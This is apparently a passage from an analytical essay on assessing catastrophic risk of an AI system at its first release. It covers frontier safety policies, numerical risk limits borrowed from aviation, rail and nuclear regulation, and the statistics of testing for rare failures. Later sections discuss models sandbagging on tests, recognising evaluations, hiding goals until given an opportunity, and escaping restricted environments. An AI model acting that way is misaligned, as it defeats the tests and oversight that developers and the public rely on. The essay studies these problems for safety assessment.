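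The threshold for automated research is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Mythos had improved faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, though with less confidence than for any previous model. So the policy is already somewhat harder to apply when a model departs from the trend, even for a company with a long series of earlier models.

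The duty to explain changes since the last Risk Report can't apply to a developer that has never written one. Such a developer would have to write a complete report before its first release, setting out every route to catastrophe and defending each estimate without relying on an earlier report. This is much more work, but it means that no assumption is accepted merely because it was in the last report.

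Anthropic did not offer Mythos to the general public, largely because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company noted that its scaling policy had not required this decision. A developer that relied only on such a policy to decide whether to release a model would therefore have been free to release Mythos widely.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. In the third version of its framework, from September 2025, these levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. The framework also covers models that might undermine human control, though in a more exploratory way. Early-warning tests have alert scores below the critical level so that staff have time to respond before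 a model reaches it. If a model does reach a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before release and releases the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

The framework calls for a risk assessment at the first external release of each new frontier model, and for later versions only if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. This suits a first release quite well, since the full assessment is the default. The early-warning scores are harder to set, because they must be far enough below the danger level to allow for how fast abilities grow between tests, and a developer usually learns that rate from its earlier models.

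| Policy | Where it leans on earlier models | What a developer without any could use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards carried over from past releases, and failure rates compared with the previous model's | A maximum failure rate for each safeguard, which hired attackers then try to exceed |
| Anthropic | An account of how the new model changes the last Risk Report | A complete first Risk Report, with outside review |
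| Google DeepMind | Early-warning margins based on the pace of past progress | Wider margins, and more frequent tests during training |
| All three | Research thresholds that refer to past rates of AI progress | Published rates for the industry as a whole |

### When a rival's system is the reference

A developer without a reference system of its own may want to use another developer's. OpenAI allows for this in a clause on "marginal risk", the risk that a release adds to what already exists. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that such a release has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to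 support its claim that it is.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made similar allowances. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic committed to delaying development if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Otherwise, it committed to matching or improving on its competitors' protections.

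Such clauses have a reasonable argument behind them. If criminals can already use an equally capable model with no filters, strict filters on a second one inconvenience honest users and prevent little harm. But a system no more dangerous than its rivals can still add risk. Suppose a criminal has a 2% chance of getting past any one developer's safeguards. With five systems whose safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting past at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, even though each later developer's safeguards are as good as those already in use.

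These clauses don't help a developer far ahead of its rivals, because it has no comparable system to point to. They would also let a newcomer that has only caught up start with weaker safeguards when it has the least evidence that its safeguards work, which is rather perverse. A newcomer should probably treat rivals' releases as evidence about what users will do, but still set its own limit on risk.

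The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about what can serve as a reference. It relaxes some requirements, notably independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model must either predate the code's safety chapter or have gone through the chapter's full risk process. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant ability tests, and have no known difference from the reference model that could be expected to increase the risk.

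A company with no earlier model has no reference of its own, and will seldom know enough about a competitor's model to use that instead. It might be able to use a model with public weights if the publisher documented it well. A company making a large jump from its earlier model can't rely on the comparison because its new model scores higher. Both companies therefore have to meet the full requirements. That seems the right default, since the lack of a reference system leads to more scrutiny.

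### How other fields handle the missing reference

American medical device regulation has the clearest set of routes to market. Most moderate-risk devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A new kind of device without a predicate falls by default into the highest-risk class. Its maker must then obtain premarket approval by showing, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

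That was excessive for devices that were new but not very dangerous, so in 1997 Congress created the De Novo route. The FDA places such a device in a lower class and sets special controls for it, such as specific tests or labels. The device can then serve as a predicate for later ones, so the first applicant in effect helps set the standard for later applicants.

In 2018 the FDA used this route for IDx-DR, an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician interpreting the image. No device on the market did this, so the makers tested the system against an absolute standard instead of a predicate. Before the trial, they set minimum scores of more than 85% for detecting patients with the disease and more than 82.5% for correctly clearing those without it. The system scored about 87% and 91%. This standard was practical because doctors could establish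 the right answer for every patient and errors were common enough to count, neither of which is true for a catastrophe that should almost never happen.

The device system also gives an example of drift. DePuy's ASR artificial hip reached the American market through comparison with earlier hips, without a clinical trial of its own. The chain of comparisons went back decades, and some of the devices in it had performed badly. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. An AI developer that clears each model by comparing it with the previous one runs a similar risk, and should return to an absolute test from time to time.

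French railway law requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one, a rule engineers call GAME, from its French initials. A driverless train may therefore introduce new software faults if it removes enough human error. European railway rules add that the system used for comparison must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must have similar functions and operate in similar conditions to the new one. If no system meets these conditions and no established code of practice covers the hazard, engineers have to estimate the risk explicitly.

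German railway engineers can set an acceptable level of risk without comparing a new railway to an older one. They start from the death rate of children between about 5 and 15, which is the lowest of any age group at roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000, to anyone's yearly risk of death. The maker of any new technology can use this baseline because it comes from ordinary life.

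Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took a similar approach when it set out tolerability limits for nuclear power in 1988. It treated a yearly risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, which was about the average risk of dying in a road accident. It considered a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators had to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. A middle band like this would be useful for AI because developers would have to keep reducing risk even after meeting the limit.

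These limits apply to the risk each person faces, so they can still allow many deaths when many people are exposed. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year to each of 60 million people would mean 6,000 expected deaths a year. The HSE therefore added a separate limit for major industrial accidents in 2001. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be less than 1 in 5,000 a year. California's law on AI also uses 50 people to define a catastrophe, but without a probability.

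The most famous numerical limit on risk comes from aviation. Regulators require that any single failure condition that could destroy a large airliner be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of that rate, which is one per billion hours.

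An AI developer cannot simply copy the figure, because it came from a long record of accidents and a list of the ways an aircraft can fail. A first release has no such record, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe. An hour of flight also has no obvious equivalent for a system that may run as a million copies. The method of division carries over better to AI.

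### Dividing a yearly limit among releases

Suppose a developer, or a government on its behalf, decides that all its releases together may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing some stated catastrophe. The number borrows the HSE's limit for the public only as an illustration, since it now applies to an event and not to one person's death. The developer plans five releases in the year. If it divides the limit equally, each may have

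(1/10,000) ÷ 5 = 1/50,000.

The chance that at least one of five independent releases causes the catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)⁵, which is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. If the releases share faults, as models from one company probably do, this chance can only be lower, so dividing the acceptable risk by the number of releases is safe in either case.

It sometimes makes sense to divide the allowed risk unequally. Four minor updates might get 1 in 100,000 each, which leaves 6 in 100,000 for a large new model. Systems also stay available after their first year. If each stays in use for two years with the same yearly risk, ten will be active at once, and each may have a yearly risk of only 1 in 100,000. A company making its first and only release could allot the full 1 in 10,000 to that system, but this total must also cover the risk of a catastrophe from the system's internal deployment.

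A limit on one developer's risk does not cap the combined risk from all developers. If ten developers each use up a yearly allowance of 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 2% over 20 years. Many people would find that far too high for a catastrophe that kills millions. A government would therefore do better to set a limit on the total risk and divide it among developers.

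A developer can turn the share for each release into a requirement for safeguards. Suppose four groups a year would seriously try to use the system for a mass attack, and each would have a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding because of the system's help if nothing stopped them. The expected number of successful attacks would then be 0.04 a year. Reducing this to 1 in 50,000, or 0.00002, requires safeguards that fail against no more than 0.00002 ÷ 0.04 = 0.0005 of such groups, or 1 in 2,000. If the developer has only shown that its safeguards stop 99 groups in 100, the expected number is 0.0004 a year, 20 times the limit.

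### Numbers that nobody can yet check

This kind of calculation is the best argument for numerical limits. "Sufficiently minimize" could describe safeguards that fail once in 100 attempts or once in 2,000, so two careful people could approve very different systems under the same words without noticing that they disagree. Numerical limits also make it easier to compare companies and to see when a limit has been loosened. They don't depend on an earlier model, so the same limit can apply to a first release and to the tenth in a series.

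The objection is that nobody can measure against such a number. In the example, the limit of 1 failure in 2,000 attempts depends on guesses about how many groups would try and how often they would succeed. If the product of those guesses is ten times too low, the limit should be 1 in 20,000, and if it is ten times too high, 1 in 200 is enough. The developer would struggle to say which is closer. Risks from a model's own hidden goals are even harder to estimate, because there is no agreed way to start the calculation. OpenAI's replays of old conversations cannot pick up events this rare. The next section covers how much testing a given limit would require.

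Unreliable risk estimates could also do harm. A company that wants to release a system has an incentive to choose the guess that favors release at each step of the estimate, and a result of "1 in 60,000" may then look more scientific than an admission that nobody knows the risk. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal to work towards and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity.

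Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in 2024. Developers would use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mostly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. Someone would still have to estimate how much harm a given capability could cause and how likely that harm was, but a rough estimate would be enough to show that a threshold was badly placed. Direct estimates of risk would be one input to the release decision until the methods for making them improved.

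This works fairly well for a system that turns out to be below the thresholds. But a developer that skips weaker versions will often end up with a system above them, and then has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. It has no previous model's safeguards to compare them with, so it has to estimate the remaining risk, even if the range is wide. If the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 and the limit is 1 in 50,000, the developer has not shown that the system is within the limit. OpenAI has treated a capability threshold as crossed when nobody can rule that out. If the same rule were applied to the risk limit, the system would not yet qualify for release.

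## What testing before release can show

In the example of the mass attack, the developer needed safeguards that fail against no more than 1 serious group in 2,000. It could hire people to attack the system and count how often they succeed. If nobody succeeds in 100 attempts, the developer has learned fairly little, because safeguards that fail once in 200 attempts on average, ten times the acceptable rate, would still withstand all 100 attempts about 61% of the time.

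### How many clean tests a limit requires

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

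p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% confidence means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials.

If a system completes a million test trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per million, at 95% confidence. That rate may be fine for a system with a thousand users, but a system used a billion times a day could fail up to 3,000 times a day. To show a failure rate below one in a billion, a developer needs about 3 billion trials without a failure.

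| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence | Trials for 95% confidence if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

To have a good chance of passing, a system must fail much less often than the limit allows. Safeguards that fail once in 2,000 attempts on average have only a 5% chance of getting through 6,000 attempts without a failure, while safeguards that fail a tenth as often have a 74% chance.

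In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test flight software for very rare failures. If a system is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running side by side. They concluded that nobody could establish such a low failure rate by testing.

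AI developers can run trials faster, because they can run huge numbers of copies at once and a short conversation takes seconds. A company that can serve a billion requests a day could generate 3 billion test replies in three days. But it also has to judge the replies, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, then 3 billion replies produce 300,000 false alarms for people to read. If the grader also misses half of the real failures, the developer needs twice as many trials. Some trials are slow however many computers the developer has. If each of 6,000 serious attacks takes a skilled team a week, the test takes about 115 team-years.

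The rule of three also assumes independent trials. A developer that runs 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each gets a million replies, but they can't reveal a dangerous prompt that isn't among the 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can conclude when tests may depend on one another. A long run without a failure may then mean only that the tests largely repeat one another, so beyond some point, more tests without a failure can reduce the confidence a cautious assessor should have.

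This reversal does not happen if the software might be entirely free of faults, but confidence still levels off. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% belief that the software is faultless and a 5% suspicion that the tests are dependent. The assessor can justify no more than about 67% confidence, however many tests the software passes. Few people would give a large language model even a 10% chance of being faultless, so the reversal is probably the relevant result for AI.

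### What a clean record supports

A developer deciding on a release mostly wants to know how likely the next stretch of use is to go well. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which people start with some belief about the failure rate and revise it as results come in. For someone who starts with no idea of the rate, the chance that a clean period of length t₀ is followed by a further clean period of length t is

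t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for some period without a failure, such as 1,000 hours, has only even odds of running that long again without one.

Under the formula, a clean pilot gives little assurance about a much larger release. If the pilot covers 10,000 uses, the chance that the next 100,000 are also clean is 1 in 11. The developer can be 95% sure of a clean run for only about the next 530 uses. To have even odds of a billion clean hours, it would first have to observe a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years.

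Knowledge from outside the tests can raise these odds, but Littlewood and Strigini found that for very demanding limits, nearly all the confidence has to come from that knowledge. In one of their examples, an engineer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, and so has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts.

Such a belief could come from earlier products. If a developer's methods have met the standard for all n earlier products, someone who knows nothing else should estimate the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is about 92% after ten successes. For a developer with no earlier products it is 50%, which reflects only the lack of evidence. The estimate assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity for software. A large jump in capability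 weakens the argument because it makes that resemblance harder to assume.

An engineer who fixes a fault may introduce a worse one, so testing has to start a new failure-free run to establish confidence in the repaired version. Retraining an AI model to remove an unwanted behaviour carries the same risk, probably to a greater degree, because it changes weights that many other behaviours depend on. Testing also tends to find the faults that cause errors most often first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

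Some regulators responded by limiting how reliable anyone could claim software to be. British nuclear guidance at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed greater reliability, its designers had to add separate protection. An AI developer can similarly add filters and monitors, but separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two filters that each miss 1 attack in 100 would together miss 1 in 10,000 only if their failures were independent.

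### Driverless cars and cautious early use

Driverless cars raised the same problem for a much wider public. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that the tests needed would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

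Harms that happen more often take much less testing to measure. Fortune's figures for 2013 include about 70 injuries for every death, so about 4 million injury-free miles would support the same claim about injuries. AI testing is likewise much better at measuring wrong answers and careless coding mistakes than rare catastrophes.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) examines how far earlier evidence could reduce the mileage needed. Someone already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the target would need 69 million death-free miles instead of 275 million. Even 69 million miles is impractical, and few developers could justify such confidence before the first drive.

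Their more useful suggestion is that a developer could try to show, for example, a 90% chance that its fleet will have no accident in the next year, without establishing the lifetime accident rate. The confidence horizon is how much further the fleet can be used before the chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. Evidence from before the launch sets the first horizon, and each stretch of safe driving extends it. A larger fleet, however, covers the permitted miles sooner.

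For a first release, the question is whether the system is safe enough for its first few hundred uses, which is far easier to answer than whether it is safe for everyone indefinitely. The same calculation can then help decide when to widen access. But it assumes that the chance of failure is the same for every use. If a system behaves well only until it gets an unusual opportunity, its excellent record would be misleading, and the calculation would overestimate how long it will stay safe.

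### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A count of failures doesn't show how close a model came to failing. If a model refuses 100 dangerous requests, the count is zero, even if one request came much closer to working than the others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures that its tests are too small to catch.

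For each test question, the researchers measure its elicitation probability, the chance that the model gives the harmful response. They can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or estimate it by asking the same question many times. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst question in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of rare floods, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

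In a hypothetical test, the worst of 100 questions draws a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. If each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of this probability by the same factor, here two-thirds, the worst of 10,000 questions should draw a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer that had tested 1,000 questions and seen no harmful answer would still have good reason to worry.

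For the main experiments, another model wrote many questions about making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, Jones and colleagues forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 questions to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. On average, though, they were off by a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

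Most of these forecasts were of the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any question would produce the keyword more than half the time. The method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do with real tools.

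The method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source, but attackers adapt to what they see, and users of a more capable model will try new things. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing questions from past usage or a small beta test, but a developer has neither before its first release. They also checked forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase, which would extend a test of 1,000 questions to a million uses. Reaching a billion would take another thousandfold increase. The method also requires the danger to rise gradually from one question to the next. If a model misbehaves only on a particular cue that nothing in the test resembles, the highest scores contain no sign of it.

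### Doubts about the test itself

All these figures depend on the tests measuring the right thing. Strigini (2025) gave a simple example of how heavily doubt about that should count. Suppose an argument supports a 1 in 10 million chance of a mishap per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of a mishap could be 1 in 100. The overall chance is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³.

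The doubt makes the risk about 10,000 times higher, and a billion more tests of the same kind would hardly change it. A backup argument would help far more. If it gave good grounds for claiming a risk of 1 in 10,000 even when the main argument failed, the total risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Doubts on this scale are realistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, point to the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments made before operation were badly wrong.

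One reason to doubt AI test results is that test inputs differ from real ones. Test prompts are often short and tidy, with one clear task, while real users paste in half-finished documents, change their minds after forty messages and connect the system to their email. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even an ordinary operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another.

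An average failure rate predicts accidents reasonably well but misuse poorly, because attackers choose their inputs. If 1 prompt in a million defeats the safeguards, a test of 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly and post it online.

Testers can also miss a system's abilities. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail because the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. Anthropic tried to limit this problem in its biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview by giving the model various tools, studying its failures, rewriting the prompts and including a version without the usual refusals. It reported the highest score that any version achieved.

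These are good practices, but thousands of users with months to experiment will probably still find tricks that the testers missed. When earlier versions of a model have been released, many of those tricks are already public. A model may also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and better prompts and tools do not necessarily overcome that.

### Models that recognise tests

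Clean test results are also less reassuring if a model can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They scored each model by how likely it was to rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1.

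The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones. More capable models have come out since, so current systems would probably score higher. An earlier benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which models worked as agents.

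Testers can also miss abilities when they ask every model the same questions. Li and colleagues found that a question that brings out this skill in one model may work badly on another, and that using a single fixed set of questions underestimated some models by up to 0.08.

Replayed conversations, which otherwise look like the best way around the problem, keep traces of the model that wrote the originals. Every model rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those from the other models. The gap remained even after the researchers deleted up to nine of the last messages and had the judging model write new ones. A developer that has only borrowed conversations cannot avoid these traces.

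Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which measures whether they can recognise a test. A model might never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks, but some models do so unprompted. Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

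If a model doesn't remark on being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of each of six open-weight models. The paper also mentions that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

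The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance, and another in which remarks about being tested had limited effect on what models did. However, several groups have changed a model's behaviour on safety tests by strengthening or suppressing its internal signs of test awareness. A model may also behave worse in a test because it treats the test as having no real consequences.

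*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use by giving it the same task in a form that it recognises as a test and in a form that looks like real use. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. The paper suggests that some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

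These studies suggest that most current models behave much the same whether or not they notice a test. That is reassuring about everyday failures, but less so about a model with hidden goals, which would be the exception. Suppose a system passes a million tests, and its developer sees a 2% chance that it passed only because it recognised them and would do harm once in every 1,000 real uses. The developer should then allow for

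0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 1,000 ≈ 23

failures per million uses instead of 3. Ten million clean tests would cut the first term to about 0.3 and leave the second at 20. At that point, the developer would do better to spend its money on making tests more realistic or on examining the model's internal workings. Realism has limits, however, because no developer can safely give a model a real opportunity to seize control of a data centre in order to see what it does.

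### What Anthropic conceded about its tests

Even an experienced developer can face these problems. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but conceded that this involved judgement calls. The model had reached the top of the scale on many of the company's most concrete tests. Failing a test can support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but a near-perfect score shows only that its ability is at least as high as the test can measure.

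Anthropic had to rely on weaker evidence. It checked whether scores were rising faster across successive models, a method it called highly noisy and backward-looking, and it collected reports from staff, which it called inherently subjective and not necessarily reliable. A developer making a first release would have no earlier models from which to measure a trend, and its staff would have no previous version to compare with the new one.

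Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and of placing too much trust in the monitoring of the model's written reasoning. It said it was "not confident" that it had found all such problems. Anthropic has years of practice, so a newcomer should probably expect to make more of these mistakes and notice fewer of them.

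Some tests were still useful. In one trial, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. All their plans had critical flaws, as did those the model produced alone, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Because there was still room to do better on this test, the result supported Anthropic's view that the model fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. Any developer can run a trial like this without an earlier model, but it is slow and covers only one kind of harm.

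Even after testing, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the threshold for help with known weapons, and it applied strong filters anyway. That is sensible, but the release decision then depends on tests of the filters rather than tests of the model's ability, and showing that the filters have a low failure rate takes thousands of realistic attacks.

### Systems that keep learning

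A test result describes a system as it was when tested. Most AI models stay fixed between updates, so until the next update the result still describes the same model, even if users and attackers have changed their habits. The learner that Sutskever described would keep changing as people used it, so its failure rate could rise or fall, and the original tests would not show which.

Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure rate changes over time. To measure that rate, testers would have to put the system into the state it would have reached at each moment of interest and test it there. Butler and Finelli thought that if measuring a constant rate was infeasible, nobody could expect measuring a changing one to be feasible.

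Learning also undermines the main advantage AI developers have in testing, the ability to run many copies at once. Testing 10,000 copies provides 10,000 times as much evidence as testing one only if the copies are alike. If a million copies each learn at a different workplace, they gradually become different systems, and a month without problems at a bank is only indirect evidence about the copy at a hospital. One copy might learn to double-check its work because its manager complains about errors, while another learns to skip the checks because its manager complains about delays.

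Evidence about a system can sometimes still apply after the system changes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using a vehicle's safe driving before a software change to support claims about the vehicle afterwards, on the assumption that the change was an improvement. Engineers may be able to defend that assumption when they have rewritten one braking routine, but it would be very hard to defend for a system that has learned thousands of small things from its users.

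The developer can make a system that learns on the job more manageable by keeping the model fixed and storing what the system learns as written notes, which staff can read and delete. It can also collect the lessons into occasional updates and test each one. But to keep showing that safeguards fail no more than once in 2,000 attacks, it would need to run about 6,000 attacks without a failure for every update, or 312,000 a year if it updated weekly. The simplest option is to let the system learn in a closed trial, freeze it, test the frozen version and release only that, but this gives up much of the benefit of learning on the job.

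## Evidence from unreleased versions and staff use

A developer that has released nothing still has weaker versions of its system. It usually trains smaller models first, to test its methods cheaply, and saves snapshots, which are copies of the main model from different points in training. These help the developer forecast what the finished system will be able to do. Staff can then use the finished system before any outsider does, which provides something closer to a track record.

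### Forecasting from smaller models and snapshots

Language models improve with scale in a fairly regular way. If a developer trains a series of models by the same method with increasing amounts of computing power C, their average error in predicting the next word usually follows a curve of the form

L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ + c.

Here c is the error that would remain no matter how much computing power the developer used. The developer finds a, b and c by fitting the curve to results from its smaller models. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final error this way, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and reported in 2023 that the forecast had been accurate.

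The developer also needs to forecast particular abilities, because nobody can tell from a low error in predicting words whether a model can hack a bank. OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's performance on programming problems, which it sorted into groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how testers score them. Suppose a dangerous project has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves the chance of failing at a step.

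| Relative computing power | Chance of failing at each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 4% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 36% |

A tester who gave the two smallest models 20 attempts each at the whole project would probably see no successes and might conclude that the ability was absent. Scoring each step separately could have allowed the tester to forecast the 36% from the same two models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring explains why many abilities had seemed to emerge abruptly in larger models.

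A forecast is more trustworthy if the developer trained all the models in the same way and the largest is not much smaller than the system in question. The developer can also test its method by, for example, fitting a curve to the four smallest of five models and forecasting the fifth. If that forecast misses badly, a forecast for a system a hundred times larger is very unreliable. The developer should write each forecast down before seeing the result, because it is easy to find a curve that fits afterwards.

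Few newcomers can afford to train a long series of models, but they can use results from other developers' models. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed in 2024 that results from about 100 public models can replace a purpose-built series, and that scores on simple tests predict fairly well how models perform as agents. This would help a company that trains its models much as everyone else does, but it would help SSI less if its approach is as different as it says.

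Snapshots of a model saved during training add almost no cost, and they come from the system the developer may release. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model and bases its conclusions partly on trends during training. Snapshots also let slow studies begin early. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its biology trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot, then compared automated test scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the released model in the ways that mattered. But a snapshot is a better guide to abilities than to behaviour. Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model when to refuse or ask permission, so an early snapshot may behave quite differently from the finished system.

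### How a jump breaks the forecast

Some jumps are real, not a product of the scoring. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles. The networks soon memorised their examples but did badly on new ones for a long time, then abruptly improved until they solved nearly all of them. Neel Nanda and colleagues later examined a similar network and found that the mechanism for solving the puzzles had been forming gradually before the scores rose. Looking inside a model might therefore give some warning of a jump, but nobody has a list of the mechanisms to look for in a large language model.

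Trends can also reverse. One test measures whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. OpenAI's models got worse at this as they got larger, until GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. Abilities also don't all improve together. Mythos performed strongly on all but one of Anthropic's automated tests of knowledge relevant to known biological weapons, and on that one it did worse than two earlier Claude models.

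The hardest behaviours to forecast are those that smaller models never show, such as breaking out of a restricted environment. If every smaller model scores zero, the developer cannot tell whether the behaviour will appear in the next model or never appear. Scoring partial progress helps here too, for instance by counting how often a model looks for a way out.

If a system's scores rise faster than forecast, the developer should also trust its other forecasts less and reassess the system before giving more people access. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos.

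### Claude Mythos Preview and the 24-hour review

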